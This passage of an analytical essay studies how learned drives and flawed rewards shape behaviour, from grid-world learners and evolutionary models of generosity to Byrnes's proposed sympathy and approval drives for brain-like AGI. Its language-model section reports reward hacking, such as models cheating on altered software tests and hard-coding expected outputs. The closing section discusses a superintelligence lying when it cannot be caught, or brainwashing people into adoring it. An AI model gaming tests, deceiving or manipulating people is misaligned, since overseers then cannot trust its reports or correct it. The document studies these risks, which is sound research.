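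### A button that satisfies every need

One of the learner's seven actions, "done", normally has no effect in these tasks. Metoyer trained 40 new learners on DoorKey with the CMA-ES drives, and changed "done" for half of them so that it reset all four needs to zero without penalty. The average score was 0.829 without the reset and 0.136 with it. All 20 learners without the reset learned to solve the task reliably, compared with 4 of the 20 that had it. The drives roughly tripled the score that learners got from the task reward alone when there was no reset, but roughly halved it when the reset was available.

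The search could not have prevented this, because a drive's response to a reset never affected any candidate's score. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable shortcuts in the search environments, but this doesn't address unforeseen ones.

Rewards for a falling drive cancel over an episode, much as they do in potential-based shaping, so their total can never exceed the drive at the start, which is 0.6396 for the CMA-ES winner. A single press on the first step collects all of it, and later presses only recover reward lost since then as the need refilled. The learner therefore did not give up the task for an easier way to collect reward.

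A typical DoorKey layout takes 17 of the 640 allowed steps to solve. A learner that pressed once and then solved the task would get 0.64 from the drives and 0.97 from the task, for a total of about 1.61. One that never solved it could get at most 0.64. These totals follow from the published weights and ignore discounting, but including it would not change which learner scores higher. Metoyer did not compute the best behaviour under the searched drives.

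The trained learners averaged 0.637 per episode from the drives with the reset and 0.592 without it. The reset therefore gained them 0.045, while most of them lost a task reward worth nearly 1, so they did badly even by their own internal reward.

### Satisfied but not solving

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) studied the same failure with the hand-designed drives and did check the best behaviour. These drives have three needs, and their total reward cannot exceed 0.75. PPO learned to solve DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the reset and 71 of 80 without it. In another task, KeyCorridorS3R1, it succeeded in none of 20 runs with the reset and all 20 without it.

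To find out which behaviour earned the most reward, Metoyer took 200 layouts of each task, found the shortest solution to each, and added up the rewards along it. With one or two presses of the reset included, the best of these routes earned at least 1.462 on every layout, while the trained DoorKey learners earned about 0.7. Metoyer also computed the best policy exactly on a simplified 7 × 5 grid. It pressed the reset once or twice and still reached the goal in 12 or 13 steps, so a perfect planner would use the shortcut and also complete the task.

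The learners hadn't settled into pressing the button over and over either. Late in training, they typically pressed it on 6% to 27% of steps in the four DoorKey settings, compared with 14% for a learner choosing at random among the seven actions. Their choices were still close to random overall. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six.

Metoyer offers an untested explanation. A beginner acting at random presses the button about once every seven steps, which is enough to keep its needs near zero, so picking up a key or opening a door brings hardly any extra reward. The drives had helped because the learner stayed unsatisfied until it did something useful, and the reset removed that guidance. The frequent small rewards from pressing may also have obscured the rare reward for reaching the goal. That would explain why 1 in 20 learners with the drives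 and the reset solved DoorKey, compared with 11 in 20 that had only the task reward.

A small penalty for pressing the reset button fixed the problem. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 learners solved the task, and with 0.1, all 20 did. Metoyer had predicted that only 3 would solve it at the higher penalty. On the simplified grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds 0.0114, so 0.1 was well above the benefit of a press. The fix requires the designer to know about the shortcut, and learning was still slower than without the button, with an average score of 0.601 compared with 0.901.

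Some learners without a working reset also wasted time by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. None of 20 did this when needs refilled at 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. At 1/20, this habit kept one need low while the other two stayed near their maximum, and the learner received a reward from its drives of between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode. Here, too, the learner was failing to maximise its internal reward.

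A better optimiser should escape these traps, since solving the task earns more reward, but the evidence for that comes from computed solutions. Metoyer used one learning algorithm with nearly the same settings throughout and did not try a stronger one.

### When the highest reward goes to bad behaviour

A better optimiser makes things worse if the highest internal return comes from something the designer doesn't want. Under the recency bonus, for example, a bird with full memory would earn more internal reward from its fixed round of all 45 actions than from the best possible foraging.

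In a small world, a designer can tell which problem a reward has by comparing the highest internal return available with the wanted behaviour and without it. In DoorKey with a free reset, solving the task allows a much higher return than not solving it, so the designer can hope that a better learner will do better. For the bird, foraging allows a lower return than not foraging, so the designer has to change the reward.

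*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained to answer legal questions with a reward that depended on surface features of the text and did not penalise failing to commit to an answer. The paper proves that a non-committal policy is optimal under such a reward, and the model learned such a policy. After training, the share of responses in the required answer format fell by 79 percentage points on 84 held-out questions, which accounted for the whole drop in accuracy.

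Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made the first systematic study of how the effects of such flaws change as learners grow stronger. They wrote nine flawed rewards, or proxies, for four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. They scored every network by the true reward, which corresponds to the objective reward. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly once networks reached a certain size.

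One of the sudden drops happened where a side road joined a highway. The designer wanted short journeys, and the proxy was the average speed of all cars. In an invented example, nine cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, everyone slows a little and all ten average 20 metres per second. If it stays stopped, the other nine can drive at 25, which raises the average for all ten to 22.5. Small networks let their car merge, but larger ones parked it on the ramp, which raised both the average speed and the average journey time. Of the 23 networks that Pan and colleagues could classify clearly in this task, 7 behaved unacceptably.

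They also tested improvements other than network size. In the traffic simulation, giving the network finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, more testing for infections gave the network better information, but the true reward tended to fall slightly. In Riverraid, longer training raised both rewards at first, then kept raising the proxy while the true reward fell. A designer who checked only the early part of that run would have thought the proxy was sound.

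The other four proxies did no such harm. One rewarded a Riverraid pilot for surviving long and shooting little, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points. A flawed reward therefore makes a stronger learner do worse only if the learner can find a behaviour that scores better on the flawed reward and worse on the true one.

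### Language models and flawed rewards

Recent research has concentrated on language models, which developers train by reinforcement learning on automatic rewards such as software tests. Raising such a score without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects published results on how reward hacking changes with model size. In some results it gets worse as models grow, in some it gets better, and in some it barely changes. A more capable model finds both shortcuts and legitimate solutions more easily, so reward hacking could increase or decrease with capability.

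*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a carried-over reward. It kept one flawed reward and changed only the size of the learner, a model that answers questions about images and should refuse dangerous requests. The reward checked only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusing. A much larger model judged the results.

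| Model size (parameters) | Answers judged to be reward hacking |
|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% |

The larger models hacked less, but the reward still harmed them. In 54.9% of comparisons, the largest model gave a worse answer than it had before reinforcement learning. When the reward also checked for words from a reference answer, the hacking rate fell to 25.5% in the smallest model and 11.9% in the largest. The original reward favoured refusing too often, yet the larger models did this less. Limited training does not necessarily bring a model to the behaviour with the highest reward, and a larger model may take longer to move towards it.

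*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no such improvement when it trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions with an unreliable AI grader. A panel of other graders judged the larger models' answers to be better, but the share of newly credited points that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate at all three sizes. A model can also be too weak to cheat. In the coding tasks of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a hacking rate of 8%, compared with 48% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The models came from different families, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

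Tests of finished models seem to contradict each other on whether stronger models take more shortcuts. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered software tests to conflict with the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of tasks. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked models to write 30 programs, from small tools to an operating system kernel. The models could see tests of individual features but not the tests that checked whether the features worked together. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, and the stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden results, though none closed it.

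In SpecBench, a working program passes every visible test, so a sufficiently capable model doesn't need a shortcut, whereas in ImpossibleBench honest work always fails the tests. This difference may explain why capability seemed to help in SpecBench and hurt in ImpossibleBench, though neither team tested this. SpecBench's gap also includes ordinary bugs, which weaker models produce more often without trying to game the tests.

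*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) provides some support. Its programming problems included nine whose tests rejected some valid answers, so honest work might not be rewarded. OpenAI's coding agent Codex cheated on four of those nine by writing the expected outputs directly into its program, but did so on only one of the other 145.

Training and instructions, as well as capability, affect how often models cheat. In ImpossibleBench, newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. On another set of its tasks, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found cheating rates from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3, a related model trained without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, cheated only 0.6% of the time. The same survey warns against inferring an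 effect of scale from such comparisons, since the models also differ in training, prompts and tasks.

A fixed set of tasks can also overstate progress. Gabor and colleagues found less reward hacking in newer Anthropic reasoning models, but could not rule out that it had only moved to harder problems. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models cheated more on harder puzzles. People give models harder work as they improve, so a model that has stopped cheating on older tasks may start again on newer ones.

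In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) concludes that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but that the evidence is mixed on whether they cheat more often. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR normally estimates how long a software task can take a human before a model's success rate falls to 50%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate for this model ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

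## What limitation a generous impulse may make up for

In a grid world, the designer can change the learner to find out which of its weaknesses a drive makes up for. With a human drive such as generosity, researchers have to infer the weakness from the drive. Economists and evolutionary psychologists have tried this with mathematical models and simulations in which reproductive success takes the place of the designer's objective.

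### Why people want more than offspring

Natural selection favours people who leave more descendants, so it could have produced people who want only descendants and work out for themselves how to get them. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that such people would do best if they fully understood how their actions affect reproduction. Real people understand this only roughly. A random sexual encounter leads to a birth about 2% of the time, and the chance varies with age and health. Learning by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births would take too long to be useful. A mutation can easily make people like carrots a little more, but it is unlikely to give them built-in knowledge of vitamin A. A liking for food and sex makes up for some of this missing knowledge.

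In the model, an agent decides once whether to accept an option, such as a meal. If it accepts, it survives to reproduce with probability *p*. If it refuses, the probability is *q*. The agent sees only a signal of each probability, *s*<sub>p</sub> and *s*<sub>q</sub>, and has to use the same rule φ to turn either signal into an estimate. The true advantage of accepting, Δ, and the agent's estimate of it, δ, are

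$$\Delta = p - q, \qquad \delta = \varphi(s_p) - \varphi(s_q)$$

The agent gets an internal reward of 1 for reproducing and *y* for the act of accepting, whatever happens afterwards. It accepts if *y* + δ is positive. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that a higher estimate never goes with a lower true advantage on average. They prove that the best *y* then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \delta = -y] = 0$$

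An agent is undecided when it estimates the advantage of accepting at exactly −*y*. If accepting is on average the better choice in these borderline cases, a slightly larger *y* would tip the agent towards accepting, and agents with the larger *y* would leave more offspring. At the best *y*, no such improvement remains. If the agent reads its signals correctly, an estimated advantage of zero means that the true advantage is also zero on average. The best *y* is then zero, so the agent needs no liking for meals.

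A drive in this model makes up only for what the agent fails to understand, however valuable the act may be. An agent that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate liking for courtship. The drive changes only borderline decisions, so its best size depends on the agent's error in those decisions rather than its typical error. Suppose the agent estimates the advantage of eating as δ, and the true advantage is 0.1 + 0.5δ on average. An agent that estimates 0.6 overrates eating, since the true advantage is 0.4. But when it estimates −0.2, the true advantage is 0, so the best drive is still a push of 0.2 towards eating.

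### When the agent learns the odds

One of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples is simple enough to show what an old drive does in a better-informed agent. The chance of success after accepting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The chance after refusing is always 1/3, but the agent's estimate of it is a random number between 0 and 1. The best *y* is 1/3. Samuelson and Swinkels stop there, but their numbers also determine the success rates of this agent and of one that has learned the true chance after refusing.

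| What the agent knows about refusing | Success with no drive | Success with a drive of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| The exact chance | 55.6% | 50.0% |

The drive recovers a little under half of what the agent loses by being ignorant. The informed agent does best with no drive, so a new search would drop it. If the old drive stays, the informed agent accepts every option, because *p* + 1/3 is always more than 1/3. It then succeeds less often than it did with the same drive before it learned anything.

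The desire for sex is a familiar example of a drive that persists even when it doesn't serve its original purpose. People using contraception still want sex, even if they know exactly how it prevents births, because the pleasure comes from the act itself. Samuelson and Swinkels make a similar point about the urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter, which people can reasonably resist because their odds of starving differ from their ancestors'.

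Better information usually calls for a weaker drive. In another of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, accepting succeeds 9/16 of the time on average and refusing half the time. If the chance of success after accepting varies only between 3/8 and 3/4, the best drive is 3/8. If it varies between 1/8 and 1, seeing the exact chance is more useful, and the best drive falls to 1/8. But they also construct a case where the agent needs a drive only in the situation where its information is more useful.

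The best drive also depends on whether the agent can survive its mistakes. Samuelson and Swinkels compare a swamp where each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal snakebite with a mushroom that kills 2 in 1,000 of those who eat it and makes the rest ill. Eating the mushroom once is more dangerous than crossing the swamp once, but survivors know not to eat it again. People who cross the swamp safely learn almost nothing about the danger, and if they keep crossing, they have a 63% chance of dying within 1,000 crossings. A built-in fear is therefore more useful for snakes than for mushrooms.

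### Mistaking a long relationship for a short one

People are often generous to strangers they never expect to meet again. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive* gives the example of tipping in a restaurant abroad. In laboratory experiments, people given money to divide with an anonymous stranger often give some away. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) argue that such generosity makes up for not knowing which meetings will be the last.

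They simulated populations of 500 agents that met in pairs. Some pairs played a single round, and others continued for an unknown number. In each round, an agent could give its partner a benefit *b* at a cost *c* = 1 to itself. Each agent saw an unreliable cue to which kind of meeting it was in, much as an accent might suggest that someone lives nearby. It used Bayes' rule to work out which kind was more likely and treated that as its belief.

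Each agent also inherited a probability of cooperating when it believed the meeting was one-off. Cooperators played tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. All other agents defected in every round. The inherited probability started near zero, and the agents reproduced in proportion to their payoffs for 10,000 generations, with small mutations.

Suppose *b* is 3, half the meetings are one-off, and the others last ten rounds on average. With moderately clear cues, an agent that believes a meeting is one-off is wrong 16% of the time. If it gives, it loses 1 in the first round. If the meeting is repeated and the partner also cooperates, the agent gains an average of nine further rounds worth 3 − 1 = 2 each, or 18. A first-generation partner recognises a repeated meeting 84% of the time. The expected gain is therefore 0.16 × 0.84 × 18 = 2.4, more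 than twice the loss.

The table gives the same calculation for three of the simulated settings, along with the rates of cooperation that evolved.

| Chance that a "one-off" belief is wrong | Average rounds in a repeated meeting | Expected future gain from paying 1 | Evolved cooperation after a "one-off" belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 | 1.07 | 87% |
| 16% | 10 | 2.40 | 96% |
| 7% | 10 | 1.12 | 47% |

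An agent that could always tell the two kinds of meeting apart would gain nothing by giving in a one-off meeting. But an agent that can't should give unless it is very sure the meeting is one-off. If partners always cooperate in repeated meetings, giving is the better choice unless the chance of a ten-round relationship is below about 5.6%, or below about 0.5% for relationships that average 100 rounds. This may explain why clearer cues reduced generosity only slightly in the simulations. Across 3,000 runs, the clarity of the cues accounted for about 1% of the variation in generosity, compared with about 33% for the length of repeated relationships.

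### Weighing the odds instead of guessing

Besides having unreliable cues, these agents are limited by rounding off their beliefs, so they treat a 16% chance of a long relationship as zero. An agent that multiplied the chance by the stakes could work out that giving is worthwhile, and would not need an impulse to give. Zimmermann and Efferson conclude that evolution in this kind of model leads to behaviour that fits an unbiased rational benchmark.

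A second set of simulations by Delton and colleagues fits this conclusion. Agents always acted on their beliefs, but evolution could change how much evidence they needed before believing that a meeting was one-off. They ended up cooperating in about 60% of one-off meetings and defecting in about 1% of repeated ones. By my calculation, an agent that weighed the odds exactly for ten-round relationships would cooperate in 66% of one-off meetings and defect in 0.8% of repeated ones.

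How an agent improves therefore affects whether it stays generous. An agent that learns to weigh the odds that a meeting is one-off can lose the impulse and still give, because giving still benefits it. But if it learns to recognise one-off meetings, giving in them no longer benefits it.

If people are generous because they overestimate their chances of meeting again, better information could correct this, but it wouldn't remove a pleasure in giving. Generosity evolved in both versions of Delton and colleagues' simulations, so the results don't show which explanation is true of people. The simulated agents also inherited their behaviour rather than learning it from rewards. A drive is one possible way to produce the same behaviour in a learner.

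### When a bad start can be repaired

Delton and colleagues' agents could never make amends after defecting. *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation* (Zefferman, 2013) added a repentant strategy, which defects in the first round but starts to cooperate if there is a second. A tit-for-tat partner punishes it for one round and then cooperates again.

With the payoffs above, an agent that mistakes a ten-round relationship for a one-off loses 18 in later benefits if it doesn't repent. A repentant agent loses only 3 in the second round, or 2.7 on average because a tenth of repeated meetings end before then. If the chance of a repeated meeting is 16%, the expected loss is 0.43. This is less than the 1 the agent would lose by giving, so it does better to defect first and apologise if necessary. A repentant agent is like the mushroom eater, who usually survives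 the first mistake and can act on it.

Zefferman also worked out when giving first is stable if agents have no cue. Across 250 combinations of benefit, relationship length and share of one-off meetings, it was stable in 85% without repentance and 64% with it. It was stable in none of them when the population also included forgiving agents, which overlook a single defection, and a second kind of repentant agent, which stops cooperating for good if its partner later defects.

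Zefferman concludes that repeated dealings can lead to many different stable customs, and that people more plausibly evolved a readiness to learn their own group's customs. On this view, people inherit a drive to follow local norms, which may or may not require generosity.

In *An independent replication*, a commentary on Zefferman's work, Delton and Krasnow (2014) reply that their own model predicts the same results. In Zefferman's last case, defecting first is best even in a relationship that is certain to be long, so there is no reason to be generous in a one-off meeting either. Delton and Krasnow had assumed that people already cooperate in long relationships, and asked what uncertainty about a relationship's length adds. The two sides still disagree about how human cooperation began, but in both models generosity to strangers depends on a bad first move leaving the person who makes it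 worse off. An agent that gets better at repairing relationships therefore needs this generosity less, even if it is no better at predicting which relationships will last.

### Thinking before giving

Bear and Rand (2016), in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, studied a different limitation, that deliberating reduces an agent's payoff. Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017), in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*, restate and extend the model. In a one-off game, an agent can give up 1 unit of payoff to give its partner 4. In a game with future consequences, two cooperators earn 3 each, and both players get nothing if only one cooperates. An agent can act on intuition, which responds the same way to both games, or deliberate, which reveals the kind of game. Deliberating reduces its payoff by an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each game.

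Always defecting on intuition is stable, because nobody gains by cooperating alone. Cooperating on intuition is also stable if more than a quarter of games have future consequences, and selection favours it once the share reaches about 30%. These cooperators deliberate only to identify one-off games, where defecting raises their payoff by 1. If 80% of games have future consequences, deliberation gains them 0.2 on average, so they deliberate only when the effort lowers their payoff by less than 0.2. This happens in 20% of games, so they cooperate on intuition in 80% of one-off games.

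By the same formula, once deliberating lowers the agent's payoff by at most 0.2, the agent always deliberates and never gives anything in a one-off game. Its intuition is still generous but no longer affects what it does.

More accurate thinking also reduces generosity. Suppose deliberation identifies the game correctly only 90% of the time, and 80% of games again have future consequences. Deliberating then saves 0.18 on average in one-off games but loses 0.24 through mistaken defections in the others. The agent therefore does better without deliberating, and it gives every time in one-off games, compared with only 80% of the time if its deliberation were perfect.

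Some evidence from people also supports this. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, David Rand's meta-analysis of 67 studies, examined experiments that pushed people towards intuition or deliberation. According to Bear and colleagues, it found that people cooperated more when pushed towards intuition if cooperating could not benefit them, and found no difference if it could. But these experiments changed how people approached a single decision, which is a much smaller change than making them more capable.

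Bear and Rand found that selection never favours agents that defect on intuition and deliberate to cooperate. Jagau and van Veelen (2017) show in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation in cooperation* that this result depends on how the costs of deliberation are distributed. Jagau (2016) reported in an earlier version, *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam*, that these agents can evolve when the costs cluster around a middle value.

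A made-up example with the payoffs above shows why. Suppose one game in five has future consequences. If every partner deliberates, an agent gains 3 in those games by deliberating, or 0.6 averaged over all games, so deliberating is worthwhile if the effort takes no more than 0.6 off its payoff. If the amount taken off is spread evenly from 0 to 1, agents deliberate only 60% of the time. That lowers the average gain to 0.36, so they deliberate even less, and this continues until nobody deliberates. If the amount is almost always about 0.5, they all keep deliberating. For these agents, making deliberation easier would increase cooperation in lasting relationships.

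In all these models, an agent deliberates to get a higher payoff, so deliberation can overrule a generous habit. A reinforcement learner, however, plans to get more internal reward. If giving is part of that reward, better planning helps it find more opportunities to give, including some that reduce its reproductive success.

### A search that found social rewards

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) ran a reward search over social drives in reinforcement learners. Five learners at a time played one of two games for 1,000 steps, and each earned a reward of 1 for every apple it collected. In Cleanup, apples grow only if a learner leaves the orchard to clean the water supply, which earns it nothing. In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples, so if the learners quickly pick them all, none grow back.

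Each learner's internal reward was its own game reward plus the output of a small neural network. In the more successful version, this network received a running record of how much reward each player had recently earned.

Without the extra reward, the five learners together scored about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. Wang and colleagues first gave each learner its own reward network, kept the networks whose own learner scored best, and formed groups at random. This didn't help in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. They then gave all five learners the same reward network and kept the networks whose groups scored best. These groups cooperated and did as well as learners with an earlier, hand-designed reward.

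Selection on individual scores also worked when Wang and colleagues grouped the most cooperative learners together, because cooperators then benefited from one another. Without a social reward, grouping them did no better than not grouping them.

The best reward for Cleanup was simple and roughly amounted to pleasure when other players were doing well. Harvest needed a more complicated reward, perhaps because the learners also had to avoid taking too many apples.

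Wang and colleagues varied the game, the reward network's inputs, how they grouped the learners, and whether each learner had its own reward network, shared one or had none. They did not compare stronger learners with weaker ones. All the learners had the same type of network and a discount factor of 0.99, although the search also adjusted their learning rates. The experiment therefore shows that a search can find a useful social reward, but not whether a more capable learner would need the same one.

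Wang and colleagues suggest that the social reward helps partly by bringing distant effects on the group into the present. At a discount factor of 0.99, an apple lost 300 steps from now counts only about 0.05 times as much as one lost now, so a social reward may make up for shortsightedness. But foresight alone can't solve Cleanup. Suppose a player gives up three apples to clean, and the cleaning produces ten more, which all five players share equally. The cleaner gets back two, so a player rewarded only for its own apples would refuse to clean even if it foresaw all this.

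### Whose success counts

Whether a new search would keep a generous drive therefore depends on whose success it measures. Delton and colleagues' payoffs show this if we assume every agent has learned to recognise one-off meetings perfectly. Half the meetings are one-off. The others last ten rounds on average, and both partners cooperate throughout. The table gives an agent's average payoff per partner.

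| The agent's behaviour in one-off meetings | Everyone else gives in them | Nobody else gives in them |
|---|---|---|
| Gives | 11.0 | 9.5 |
| Defects | 11.5 | 10.0 |

In one-off meetings, an agent does better by defecting, whatever the others do. If selection favours individual success, the generous drive is no longer useful, and a search that scored each agent separately would drop it. But once every agent has dropped it, they average 10 each instead of 11.

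If the search scores the whole group, it keeps the generosity even when learners have perfect information, because the group still does better when everyone gives. A new search might still replace the drive with a more precise reward that also leads the learner to act for the others' benefit. For a highly capable learner in Cleanup, for example, the group's total number of apples might be a better reward than pleasure at other players' recent success.

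Human evolution may have involved selection through both repeated dealings and competition between groups. *Super-additive cooperation* found that neither reliably sustains cooperation by itself when people can choose how much to give. So it is hard to say which objective a human drive served, or whether a new search with that objective would keep that drive.

Even with a clear answer, we would not know what the old drive does if it stays in place. In the table, a well-informed agent that keeps giving while everyone else gives loses only half a point per partner, and its partners gain more than that. But suppose its generosity comes from an internal reward of 1.1 for each gift, just enough to outweigh the cost of 1. If the agent later finds a way to make worthless gifts that cost 0.1 each, it comes out 1.0 ahead each time. A search for either individual success or the common good would discard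 this reward, but an agent that still had it would keep making the worthless gifts.

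## Sympathy and approval drives in a brain-like AGI

The agent that keeps making worthless gifts gets its reward for giving, so it has no reason to care whether anyone benefits. A reward for the other person's happiness would give it one. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms, thinks people have a built-in reward of this sort, and another for having others think well of them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he considers how programmers might put modified versions of both into a brain-like AGI, and what could go wrong.

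Evolution optimized for reproduction, but Byrnes wants an AGI that helps bring about a future people would be glad to live in. Putting a human social drive in a machine would therefore change the objective as well as the learner and its surroundings. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, and the drives are hypotheses about the brain, so the cases for and against the plan rest almost entirely on argument.

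### A learning system and a steering system

In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his introduction to brain-like AGI (revised January 2026), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. It produces useless output at first and learns from experience. Genes, rather than experience, wire the Steering Subsystem, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, to do particular jobs, such as raising goosebumps in the cold, and to send rewards to the Learning Subsystem. A squirrel's Learning Subsystem may work much like a human's, but it learns different things because the squirrel's Steering Subsystem rewards burying nuts. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses this picture as a source of ideas for AI alignment.

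The steering system can't read what the learning system has learned. Genes can't specify in advance which neurons in the cortex will come to represent debt, or a particular friend, so they can't attach a reward to those neurons. The steering system instead relies on its own crude senses. A mouse's brainstem, for example, detects dark shapes expanding overhead, which are often birds, and makes the mouse run. So the steering system can only provide a reward for other people's happiness if it has some way to detect that another person is happy.

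Byrnes doesn't think a machine needs social drives to be intelligent, because high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of them and still understand the world well. He expects programmers to leave such drives out of a brain-like AGI unless someone works out how to build them and persuades the programmers to include them.

A learner that knows nothing probably needs a curiosity drive to get started, but Byrnes thinks programmers could switch it off later, because a knowledgeable AGI would look for information whenever this helped with its other goals. Skill doesn't replace sympathy in the same way, because without the drive, a capable AGI would help people only when helping them served some other goal. Programmers who want more than that will need sympathy, or something like it, even in the most capable machine. Whether the drive would still work in such a machine is an open question.

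### From sympathy to pride

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes how another person's feelings could produce reward in oneself. Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of a person". Part of the learning system learns to predict this signal, so thinking about an absent friend also switches it on. The signal briefly draws attention away from the feelings in one's own body, so any sign of feeling in the cortex at that moment comes from one's picture of the other person. The steering system can then treat it as the other person's feeling and turn it into a reward.

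Byrnes is sure about the detectors and the learned predictions, and fairly confident about the reading of other people's feelings. He calls the specific social drives he builds on them "much more new and speculative". As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that would mark another person as a friend or an enemy.

Sympathy Reward is the pleasure people get when a friend or someone they admire seems happy, and the displeasure they get when that person seems to suffer. The same circuit produces Approval Reward when that person is thinking about them. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes adds that both rewards change sign for enemies, so an enemy's suffering feels good and picking a fight becomes attractive. He would prefer to leave these hostile versions out of an AGI.

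Giving an AGI friendly drives without hostile ones may be harder than it sounds. A reader of *Social drives 1* pointed out that a close friend's success can hurt more than a stranger's, and that people can feel compassion for an injured enemy soldier. Neither fits a simple switch between friend and enemy. Another reader, commenting on the 2026 *Notes*, expects the processes that produce friendship to produce enmity as well, and more capable systems to resist attempts to separate the two. Byrnes suspects that an AGI might need a little spite, perhaps only during training, because an AGI that lacks an emotion may be unable to simulate it in others.

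Both rewards can come from thought alone, and Byrnes explains why with the example of a spider. Seeing a spider feels bad, and the brain learns to predict that feeling from related thoughts. The prediction itself triggers the feeling, so knowing that a spider is nearby feels bad even with closed eyes. If only the sight felt bad, people would learn to close their eyes to feel better. Similarly, people can enjoy the happiness of a friend in another country, or a compliment they understood only an hour later.

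According to *Social drives 2*, also from 2025, imagined approval grows into pride. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans might put on a pair, briefly picture their reaction, and feel a faint version of the reward that their real approval would bring. Byrnes guesses that some people imagine approval like this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. The habit shapes how they see themselves and which desires they regard as truly their own.

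Approval Reward differs from an ordinary reward for good behaviour because it responds to the learner's own thoughts as well as to what other people see. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (Byrnes, 2025) illustrates the ordinary kind with an owner who secretly presses a reward button when they notice a robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want its owner to notice, and to deceive the owner if that works.

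Approval may also make up for limited planning. In the same essay, Byrnes considers an 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor in 15 years. The student has never become a doctor, so past rewards can't have taught them that the class is worth taking. Byrnes thinks such a student is almost always motivated by the immediate reward of approval, real or imagined, and that people who save up for a car enjoy feeling proud of the plan. If he is right, approval serves the same purpose as the altered cost function that got a simulated car to change lanes when the benefit lay beyond its planning horizon. An AGI that gave distant results their full weight would not need this help. But Byrnes mainly wants approval as a source of honesty and restraint, which better planning would not provide.

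Byrnes warns that these drives have so far worked only in learners with a human body, in a human culture and at human speed. Culture came up when a reader of *Social drives 2* asked how approval could lead people to punish harmless offences such as bad clothes. Such punishment wins approval only if onlookers already take it as a sign of good taste. Byrnes replied that the custom could have started with anger at people who get in one's way. Onlookers learn that anger shows what someone cares about, and people can then win approval by displaying it. An AGI among different onlookers could learn quite different norms from the same drive. A machine that thinks 100 times as fast as a person would also have 100 times as many thoughts between one human reaction and the next, with only imagined approval to guide them.

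### Honesty when nobody can catch a lie

In the 2026 *Notes*, Byrnes has a pessimist and an optimist argue about how these drives would hold up in a superintelligent machine. The pessimist begins by noting that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. People can rarely be certain of getting away with a lie, but a superintelligence might find plans that gave it practically no chance of being caught.

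Suppose a lie gains the learner *g*, exposure costs it *S* in shame, and the chance of exposure is *p*. If only shame holds it back, the learner lies when *g* > *pS*. With *g* = 1 and *S* = 100, it stays honest when the chance of exposure is 2% and lies when the chance is 0.5%. Now suppose that lying also costs it *k* in pride, whether or not anyone finds out. It then lies only when

$$g > pS + k$$

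Once *p* falls to zero, pride alone has to outweigh the whole gain, which may also be larger for a more powerful learner.

The relevant human limits are that people can't perfectly predict who might find out, and they lack power over those who do. An AGI without these limits could do worse than lie. The pessimist says that if it wanted people's admiration, it might brainwash them into adoring it.

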